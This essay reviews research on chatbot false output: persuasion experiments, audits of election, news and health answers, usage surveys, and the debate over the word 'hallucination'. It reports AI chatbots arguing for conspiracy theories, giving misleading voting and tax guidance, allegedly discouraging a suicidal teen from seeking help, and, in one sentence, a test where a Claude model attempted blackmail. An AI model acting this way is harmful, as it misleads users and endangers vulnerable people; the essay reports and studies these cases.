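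The results of the accuracy instruction partly support this explanation. The instruction cut the share of plainly false claims made in favour of the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank by roughly two-thirds. Part of this reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. These conversations reduced belief by 14 points. But the instruction also weakened the conversations in which GPT-4o did promote the theory, which had only 64% of the standard version's effect. The team detected no loss of effect in the debunking conversations.

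Belief still rose by 4.6 points when nearly all the claims were true. A chatbot can mislead with accurate facts by picking suggestive ones and leaving out context, and the researchers point out that fact-checkers cannot flag a correct statement. An error rate that counts false sentences would also miss this problem. Wachter and colleagues address it in their definition of careless speech, which includes missing context and one-sided sources.

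The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its level before the experiment. The second experiment gave a similar result. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were ideal for correction. The researchers knew what each participant had heard and corrected it immediately, whereas someone who gets a false answer at home usually has nobody to tell them it is false.

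Unlike the conversations in these experiments, ordinary false output, such as a wrong date, isn't meant to persuade anyone and rarely comes with several turns of argument. The experiments therefore probably overstate how far a typical error moves a belief. But the participants had already heard of their theory and had doubts about it. Someone who asks for a date or a dose may have no opinion, and then even an answer given without argument can convince them.

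In the same study, people who trusted AI more changed their views further in either direction, while frequent users of AI and, to a lesser extent, more educated people changed theirs less. Political identity and age made no reliable difference. The result for frequent users is mildly reassuring because it may mean that people become more cautious as they use AI. But frequent users could also differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

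Readers are bad at telling a chatbot's true statements from its false ones, which is the important finding for the argument from effect. Steyvers and colleagues found this with trivia and exam questions, and Costello and colleagues with conspiracy theories. These experiments are good evidence that readers believe a substantial share of false answers on subjects they don't know, but weaker evidence that fluency in the narrow sense is the cause. There is some evidence that length, a friendly manner and a mass of apparent facts make answers more believable, and readers may often believe an answer simply because nothing in it looks wrong.

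### From believing an answer to using it

Researchers have less evidence on what people do with false answers, and most of it comes from quizzes. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants first judged the model's answer and then gave their own. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy nearly matched the model's, at 51% compared with 52% for GPT-3.5.

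Going along with the model was often sensible, even though it looks like overreliance. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. They had no better source, and using their own knowledge made their answers slightly less accurate. Deferring to a doubtful source is reasonable when the source is more likely to be right than the person consulting it. It becomes a problem when the person could easily have looked the answer up, or when acting on a wrong answer does far more harm than leaving the question open.

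Yazan and colleagues studied people who could check a chatbot's answers during a search, and found that a warm manner increased agreement with incorrect answers. Whether people checked at all depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never checking. The average effect of warmth is therefore a poor guide to how any one user will respond, and people who never check are exposed to every error however the chatbot is worded.

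Studies disagree about whether politeness makes people more likely to believe false answers. Purdue University researchers found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained misinformation, according to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024). People tended to trust the answers anyway, apparently because they were polite and well expressed. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, ran an experiment with a difficult quiz and found that politeness made people less susceptible to false output.

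The experiment by Pak and colleagues deserves more weight on this point because it deliberately varied the chatbot's etiquette. In the Purdue research, ChatGPT's answers were also wordier than human ones, so length may explain some of the trust attributed to politeness. Politeness and warmth may also work differently. A polite chatbot might leave people room to disagree, whereas a warm one might make disagreement feel unkind. This is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment that varied both.

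Costello and colleagues came closest to measuring how a false belief might spread. In their fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and said how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by only about nine points, and the increase could have been due to chance. Gemini's effect was smaller still, although all three chatbots had changed private beliefs by 16 to 23 points.

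The most likely reason is that people are careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. This gives some support to Simon and colleagues, who saw no clear way for good-faith mistakes to spread. It also fits the worry that false beliefs from chatbots stay where fact-checkers can't see them. But people know that conspiracy theories are disreputable, while mistakes such as a wrong opening time, a misdated treaty or a false side effect of a common drug carry no such stigma. Someone who believes one of these has little reason to hesitate before sharing it.

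## How often false answers reach the public and what harm they do

Audits published in 2026 report failure rates of about 6% to 90% for consumer chatbots. The rates differ mainly because auditors asked different questions and counted different things as failures. Some tested chatbots that were more than a year old by the time the results came out. To estimate how many people get false answers, one needs to know how often chatbots make errors that could mislead people on the kinds of questions they really ask.

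### What counts as a failure

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *The Washington Post* had six popular chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every county in the country. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports the newspaper's findings from more than 3,000 of these guides. 48% of the guides didn't name the address's congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one.

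Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but that is the share of guides that named no district. The other 52% named one, and 22% of those named the wrong one. About 41% of all guides therefore gave the right district and 11% gave the wrong one. A voter whose guide leaves out the district has to look it up, while a voter given the wrong district may study candidates who aren't on the ballot. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually gave none. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave a wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses.

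The 11% counts only errors about districts, so the share of guides with any error is probably higher. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude named two people as candidates for the Senate in Wyoming when they were running for state offices.

The definition of failure matters even more in a study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If every factual error counted as a failure, more than half of the election answers failed without containing one. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) likewise reports that chatbots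 can get facts right while failing on context and judgement. These are real faults, and many of them would count as careless speech, but the 90% figure far overstates the share of answers that were false.

The best-known figure on news also needs caution. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reported at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, while 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation. Gemini did much worse than the others because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. The raters worked for broadcasters, which have an interest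 in how chatbots treat their journalism, and raters without that interest might have been more lenient about missing credits.

Longer answers also tend to do worse in audits that mark each answer as a whole. If each claim a chatbot makes has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims will contain at least one error about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). News answers usually contain many claims, so 20% of answers can be inaccurate even if a much smaller share of sentences is false.

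### Which questions the auditors ask

A study in *BMJ Open* produced the widely repeated claim that half of chatbots' health answers are bad. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), the researchers asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated all 250 answers, classing 30% as somewhat problematic and 20% as highly problematic.

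The study classed an answer as "problematic" if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. That category is broader than "wrong", the word used in the title of one account of the study, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*. An answer could be problematic without containing a false sentence, for example by giving an unproven remedy the same weight as a proven one.

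The researchers also wrote the questions to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but not to estimate how often people get problematic answers in everyday use. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common such answers are. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. That result may carry over to everyday use, because people often ask open-ended questions there too.

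The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects such as wars and royal quarrels. Several models gave false answers, both before and after the charity published its own articles about the claims, so publishing a fact-check did not reliably prevent the error. But the charity picked these topics because people were spreading falsehoods about them, so the result is a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions.

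In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. With so few claims, this rate depends heavily on which ones were chosen. A single claim that every chatbot repeated would account for ten percentage points.

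Some of the falsehoods in such tests are planted. Euronews (2025) describes an earlier audit in which six chatbots stated as fact that the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio. NPR, the American public radio network, wrote 30 questions with NewsGuard about Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". They may have improved since January, or the narratives may have been easier to recognise.

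Audits that use more ordinary questions produce less alarming results. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. The most revealing errors were mundane, with chatbots giving outdated figures as current or presenting a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

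The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official government sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but that quality fell for specialised or less common queries and the models rarely answered that they did not know. Accuracy also varied by question in the EBU study. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

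The consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. TechRound lists scores of 70% for the AI Overviews in Google's search results, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. The scores rate the quality of the answers, so ChatGPT's 64% doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were false.

### Old chatbots and current ones

The *BMJ Open* team tested chatbots in February 2025, more than a year before readers saw the headlines. The EBU study's answers date from May and June 2025, yet Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026. Chatbots can change a lot in that time. When the BBC repeated its earlier audit as part of the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the chatbots refused fewer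 questions (0.5%, down from 3%).

The consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions about deadlines, polling places and procedures to seven chatbots for a non-profit. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays NPR's account of the results from October 2026. Of the answers, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

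Error rates varied widely around the average. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The rate for the other four chatbots was about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings. Still, an error rate of one in ten is high for questions that have an official answer.

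The table sets a narrow count beside a broad one for each audit that allows it.

| Subject and date | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Voting procedures, tested October 2026 | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |
| Congressional district, published October 2026 | 11% wrong | 59% wrong or missing |
| Elections, published May 2026 | 36% with a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |
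| News, tested May–June 2025 | 20% with a significant accuracy problem | 45% with any significant problem |
| Health, tested February 2025 | 20% highly problematic | 50% somewhat or highly problematic |

In every row the broad count is at least twice the narrow one. The narrow counts are more useful for judging whether chatbots misinform the public, and the voting figures are the best of them because they are recent and come from real voters' questions. They are weak evidence about other subjects. A chatbot may do better on chemistry, which changes slowly and is covered in many textbooks, than on a county's registration deadline.

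### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) reports that about a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day.

News is a less common use of chatbots, but a growing one. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% do so rarely and 65% never do. In the UK, one in five people use AI to access news, according to an Ofcom survey described in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). Many more people see AI answers they didn't ask for. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*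 (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, so surveys about chatbots alone miss much of the exposure.

Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57%, or about a fifth of all adults, say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. This figure is hard to interpret because readers probably don't believe the errors they notice. The survey also can't capture the errors people missed, and most users have little chance of finding them. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

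*7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a poll in which 37% of British adults had used a chatbot for mental health support. In the Which? survey, one in five said they always or often rely on AI for medical matters. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) describes people who use chatbots to diagnose themselves or interpret lab results, nearly all of whom find the information helpful. This doesn't show that the information is accurate, because people without specialist knowledge are poor at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

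Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information vary widely, and the surveys behind them asked different questions. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections in mid-October 2026. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, though people don't always do what they plan. Schaul and Duncan mention a third survey, in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. That figure may include people who read AI search summaries or used AI during earlier elections.

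### From an answer to an action

The formula for false beliefs, N × f × b (answers × share false × share believed), needs one more factor to cover behaviour. If a is the share of believers who act on the answer, the number of people who act on a false answer is

N × f × b × a.

The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in the 2026 elections. It assumes that each American who used a chatbot for election information asked one question about how to vote. Most of them actually asked about candidates or issues, while some will have asked several questions about voting. The shares of people who believe an answer and act on it are invented.

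| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one question about how to vote | 8% of about 270 million adults | 21.6 million |
| Get an answer that could mislead them | 5.9% | 1.27 million |
| Believe it | 50% | 637,000 |
| Act on it | 5% | 32,000 |

Some of these assumptions are much less certain than others. Replacing the 8% with the two in five from the third survey multiplies the result by five. Using the broader error rate of 13.9% slightly more than doubles it. Experiments give some guidance on how often people believe a model's answers. In one, people chose the model's answer to a quiz question 82% of the time, so the share for voting questions might plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%, a range of less than a factor of three.

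The share of people who act on what they believe is the least certain figure, and none of these audits and surveys measured it. It could be very small, since a false registration deadline doesn't harm someone who registered years ago, and many people will see the right date on a poster or hear it from a relative. But it could be large among first-time voters who leave registration late. The total falls to about 3,200 people if the share is 0.5% and rises to about 191,000 if it is 30%. More precise audits would hardly narrow that range, because they only improve the estimate of f.

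Multiplying averages can mislead too. People may check an answer more carefully when a lot depends on it, and they would then act on the most dangerous errors less often than average. The total also includes people who would have got the date wrong even without a chatbot.

### Harm on record and harm inferred

The auditors rated answers but did not follow the people who used them, so most of what they report about harm is conditional. They say the voting errors "could" mislead someone and the health answers could "plausibly" lead to harm. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted that answer could lose the chance to vote.

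The Which? investigation has a similar example about money. One question deliberately gave the annual allowance for ISAs, a British type of tax-free savings account, as £25,000 when the real limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the mistake and gave guidance that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Nobody lost money because the person asking was a tester, but members of the public do make this kind of mistake, so it is reasonable to infer that such answers could harm them.

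Many of the documented cases of harm involve professionals. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. A technology reporter lost his job after publishing quotes that an AI tool had made up. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite non-existent cases. These errors came to light because the writers and lawyers published them under their own names, where other people could check them. Someone who misreads a lab result at home after asking a chatbot leaves no public record, so the documented cases don't show that professionals suffer most.

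Some of the gravest allegations against chatbot makers have little to do with false statements of fact. Stokel-Walker describes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help and helped him plan his death. If the allegations are true, the harm came from how the chatbot responded to a person in crisis. An accurate chatbot could do the same, so the case is not evidence of harm from false output.

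Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That figure covers content circulating in public, so the growth of AI fakery doesn't show how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer to somebody who asks a question.

The evidence is better for one of the slower harms that Wachter and colleagues predicted, in which errors pass from machines into public sources and back. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the false voter guides to websites that appeared to be largely AI-generated. One such site, which labels much of its content as AI-generated, put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT cited the site and repeated the mistake. The site's owner has since corrected it. It is unclear whether AI made the original mistake, but the case shows that a widely used chatbot can rely on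 a small, unchecked website.

A fairly large number of harmed voters could go unnoticed. The 32,000 people in the illustration would average about ten per county. An election office that turned away ten more people than usual would have little reason to suspect a common cause, and probably wouldn't ask them where they got the wrong date.

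## Whether a different word would change what people think

Changing the word for false output would take very little effort, so it would be worth doing if it made even a few more users check a chatbot's answers. Critics of "hallucination" have suggested several replacements. Most of them assume that the word affects how people understand chatbots, but the relevant experiments have found much smaller effects than the critics expect.

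### The proposed replacements

*AI Hallucinations* searched fourteen databases for definitions of "hallucination" and found no consistent usage and several rival terms. "Confabulation" is probably the best known. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) defends it because a confabulation is an ill-grounded memory. A language model relies on statistical relationships among words instead of facts, and it hasn't misperceived the user's prompt, so its errors look more like bad memory than bad perception.

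The word "confabulation" suits a reference that a chatbot has made up. It fits less well when a chatbot repeats someone else's false claim, as Google's search summary did with the joke about microscopic bees. The system was following a document, so it wasn't filling a gap in its information.

"Fabrication" has the same weakness, but 40.46% preferred it in a study of researchers' views cited by Kim and colleagues. That study is probably a 2024 one by Venkit and colleagues, who, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), audited 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. Kim and colleagues also cite their source for the finding that fewer and fewer papers define "hallucination", which fits a study that included an audit. The percentage doesn't quite fit 171 people, since 69 of them would be 40.35% and 70 would be 40.94%, so it may be a share of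 answers instead.

Either way, the figure describes what specialists prefer, and Venkit and colleagues found a gap between how researchers define the problem and how users experience it. In everyday English, someone who fabricates evidence is lying. A newcomer who reads that a chatbot "fabricated" a source might therefore conclude that it meant to deceive, an impression "confabulation" avoids.

In *'AI lost the prompt!'*, Ariso and Bannister (2025) draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between errors and irregularities. People can make sense of an error. If a chatbot dates the Treaty of Utrecht to 1731 instead of 1713, a reader can see that two digits have been swapped. An irregularity, such as a claim that the number seven signed the treaty, violates one of the certainties that make language meaningful, so people can't make sense of it at all. Ariso and Bannister set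 out criteria for a replacement term that would cover both, rather than offering "error" and "irregularity" as the new vocabulary, and they don't expect to settle the debate.

Their distinction helps show which false answers should worry the public. Many people will believe a wrong date, but hardly anyone will believe that a number signed a treaty. A single term for both shares a fault with "hallucination", because it groups harmless nonsense with errors as plausible as a wrong drug dose.

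United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* prefers "prediction error", which at least refers to what the program does. But taken literally, the term is often wrong, because a model can predict text correctly and still produce a false statement. This happens when it repeats a popular misconception that is common in its training text.

### The case against every mental metaphor

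The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry think that looking for a better metaphor is the wrong approach. They start from a theory by George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, in which a metaphor helps people understand an unfamiliar thing by matching it with a familiar one. "I'm a little rusty today" works because people know what happens to a neglected machine and can match that to a neglected skill. Pantsar and Fabry describe three ways in which a metaphor can fail:

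- The two things are too different. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out that snakes can kill.
- Nobody has found a workable way to match their features, as with "mathematics is poetry".
- The supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear, as with "life is hell".

They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Specialists disagree about what hallucinations are. There is no evidence that chatbots perceive anything, an objection the Glasgow philosophers also raised. Hallucinating also involves perception, whereas producing a sentence is a kind of action, so their features don't match.

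Pantsar and Fabry consider "confabulation" little better, since it has no agreed definition either. Restricting it to false memories would solve that problem, but people who confabulate in this sense seem to remember an event from their own lives, and a chatbot has no such events to remember. Pantsar and Fabry also reject "bullshit", because it implies that the chatbot has an agenda. The abstract of their paper's published version, in the journal *Synthese*, lists only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" as the most popular metaphors.

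These tests seem too strict, because useful expressions fail them too. A computer's "memory" holds no recollections of its past, and psychologists have several competing accounts of what memory is. People still learn something true from the term, such as that they may have to delete files when the memory is full. Like computer "virus", the word should be judged by whether readers draw false conclusions from it.

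Pantsar and Fabry consider a similar objection, that the metaphors rest on everyday ideas and not on scientific ones. They reply that scholars should prefer precise concepts, and that everyday ideas vary from person to person, as studies of "pain" and "lying" have found. Their first point is good for academic papers but doesn't apply to newspapers. Their second would also rule out phrases like "a painful defeat", which people understand well enough without agreeing on exactly what pain is.

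They also answer the complaint that the dispute is only about words. They say most people know that a thermostat has no desires but may be less sure about a chatbot, so some will take the metaphor literally. They cite no experiment on how readers understand "hallucination" to support this.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report that "hallucination" may suggest human qualities and give people a wrong picture of how the model learns, but kept using the word. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies have a commercial reason to keep it, because it may help disguise a weakness of the product. That is possible, but researchers were using the word before ChatGPT existed, and a company that wanted a reassuring word could surely have found a better one.

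Pantsar and Fabry would rather use plain words such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". These describe the sentence rather than the machine, so they don't imply that the machine has a mind. They also apply equally well to an invented reference, an outdated figure and the bees. But they are bland. Every source is sometimes inaccurate, and these words don't indicate that the false answer reads just like a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* justified "hallucination" partly by that resemblance. A writer who wants to keep the warning could use a phrase such as "a confident wrong answer" or "a source that doesn't exist".

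In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to everyday wording, such as saying that AI makes "mistakes" or answers questions, because it risks hiding how much these systems differ from human thought. Pantsar and Fabry, by contrast, use "mistakes" in their title. Few journalists will follow the stricter rule for long, because it requires them to write something like "a person used the system to produce text, and the text was false".

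Østergaard and Nielbo, whom Pantsar and Fabry cite, call "hallucination" a "highly stigmatizing metaphor", since hallucinations are a symptom of illnesses such as schizophrenia. That would be a reason to drop the word even if it misled nobody about machines. It is also a reason to avoid "confabulation", which is a symptom of dementia.

### Keeping the word and dividing it by behaviour

Kim and colleagues take the opposite approach. They keep "hallucination" as a cover term for confident wrong answers and divide it according to what happens when someone asks again. The tester rephrases the question without adding hints, varies the instructions, and changes the settings that control how the program picks its words. The results decide the label:

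- If any variant produces the right answer, the original error was a "semantic illusion".
- If every variant produces a wrong answer and none expresses doubt, it was a "confabulation".
- If no variant produces the right answer but at least one expresses doubt, the case counts as uncertainty and not as a hallucination.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people who fail to apply what they know to a question. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

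The distinction is useful because the two kinds of error respond to different fixes. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models and found that those for fixing errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Methods for detecting hallucinations flagged expressions of doubt more often than they flagged hallucinations. The team also audited 91 papers. About 14 concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but about ten of those had not checked whether rephrasing the question would have been enough.

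About ten rephrasings are usually enough for a stable label. The label "confabulation" is always provisional, because an eleventh rephrasing might produce the right answer and change the label to "semantic illusion", which no further test can reverse. A lucky guess can also produce the wrong label. If a model knows nothing about a question with four possible answers and guesses afresh each time, its chance of being right at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, and a single right answer would suggest that it had the knowledge all along. For a birthday, with 365 possible answers, the chance is under 3%. The test therefore suits open-ended questions better than multiple-choice ones.

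Both new labels are still metaphors from psychology, so Pantsar and Fabry would presumably reject them. This matters less in a technical paper, because the test fixes what each label means. A newspaper reader who sees "confabulation" won't know about the test. Even specialists find it hard to keep to distinctions they approve of. Of the 24 authors whom Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

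### An experiment with matched texts

Live Science's *ChatGPT isn’t 'hallucinating' — it's just churning out BS* states the assumption behind most of these proposals: "the terminology we use affects public understanding of technology". As an example, it says that the term "self-driving" lulled people into a false sense of security in their cars. The comparison is loose because "self-driving" implies that the car can drive itself, whereas "hallucination" doesn't imply any ability and often appears in warnings.

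Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like language in general changes what people think of AI. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions.

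Some participants read about language models, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers edited each article into two versions with the same content. The human-like version used verbs that people associate with human abilities and made the AI the one that acts, while the plain version used more mechanical verbs and described AI as a tool that people use. For example, the researchers wrote in the human-like version that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the plain version that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

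The questions covered five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The questions about responsibility are directly relevant to false output. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer finds the restaurant closed. In another, it gives wrong information about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. Critics of human-like language expect it to shift blame towards the AI system.

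Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses:

BF₀₁ = P(results, if the wording makes no difference) / P(results, if it makes a difference).

When an ordinary significance test finds no significant effect, it can't show whether the effect is absent or the sample was too small. A Bayes factor helps distinguish these cases. Here, a value of 7 means the results are seven times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does, while a value near 1 means they are about equally probable either way. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong evidence.

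The probability that the wording has no effect depends on both the factor and what someone believed beforehand. A person who began with even odds and saw a factor of 7.3 should end up about 88% sure that the wording makes no difference (7.3/8.3). A critic who began 90% sure that it does make a difference should end up about 55% sure that it does.

The table shows the factors for blame. Higher numbers are stronger evidence that the wording made no difference.

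| Who is responsible | Texts on language models | Texts on recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 2.6 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| The developer or deployer | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| The AI system | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.3 |

Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will equal human teachers. For the texts on language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven outcomes, and there was no more than weak evidence of an effect on any outcome.

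The combined figures are a little too reassuring because they average small shifts in opposite directions, which nearly cancel out. The human-like text on language models led people to place slightly more responsibility on the AI and slightly less on the user than the plain text did. Each shift was about 0.06 of a place in the ranking, as if six people in a hundred had moved the AI up by one. Critics predict shifts in this direction, but these could easily be due to chance. The texts on recommendation systems produced small shifts the other way.

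The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect but weak evidence against a small one. Hou and colleagues assumed that a small but meaningful effect would be about an eighth of the width of each scale. When they halved that, only two of the 13 outcomes for language models still passed the threshold of 3. By a rough calculation, a conventional test with about 170 people in each language-model group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations and would miss most smaller ones.

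### The text that did change opinions

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people extracts about the dangers of AI to check that a single session could change anyone's mind. The extracts covered catastrophic risks, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a test in which a Claude model attempted blackmail. Afterwards the readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 for the first result and 37 for the second.

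The alarming text probably also made its readers more worried about losing control of AI, relative to the other groups, an effect that was missed in the analysis. Participants saw different statements about losing control before and after reading, and the later ones were more extreme, so agreement fell in every group. But it fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read the alarming text, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 among the others.

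Even this text did not noticeably change whom people blamed. The evidence favoured no change for users and developers and was inconclusive for the AI itself. The check therefore shows that opinions about AI's effect on society can shift in one session, but it does not show this for opinions about blame. People may have settled views on who is responsible for a faulty product, which wording would not easily change. Or the rankings may be too crude to detect a small change.

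None of the five texts contains the word "hallucination". Hou and colleagues mention it in their introduction as an example of language that may suggest a model has experiences and perceives things, but they tested a general style of writing. They also didn't ask participants whether a language model perceives, remembers or checks anything. A participant could have formed a false idea of how chatbots produce their answers and still have ranked the user, the developer and the AI as before.

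A writing task measured more directly how people picture chatbots. Before and after reading, participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like expressions they used. For the texts on language models, the Bayes factor was 18 in favour of no difference. Reading that a model "thinks" apparently did not lead people to describe chatbots in more human terms.

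Hou and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. Inie and colleagues (2024) found that human-like descriptions of AI products did not affect trust overall. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" on cars' AI systems and also found no overall effect on people's judgements. Both studies left open the possibility that the effect depends on the technology, the wording and what researchers measure. Bender and Inie both worked on the 2024 experiment and still argue against human-like language. Their position is consistent with its result, because a description can hide a system's limits without making anyone trust it more.

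### Presenting a chatbot as a companion

Changing the whole message has a clearer effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video explained how a language model predicts the next word, another showed what people can use it for, and the third presented it as a companion that might connect with its users. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

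People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 overall, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were also higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 versus 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62), while ratings of physical capacities did not differ. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had inferred more than the video told them.

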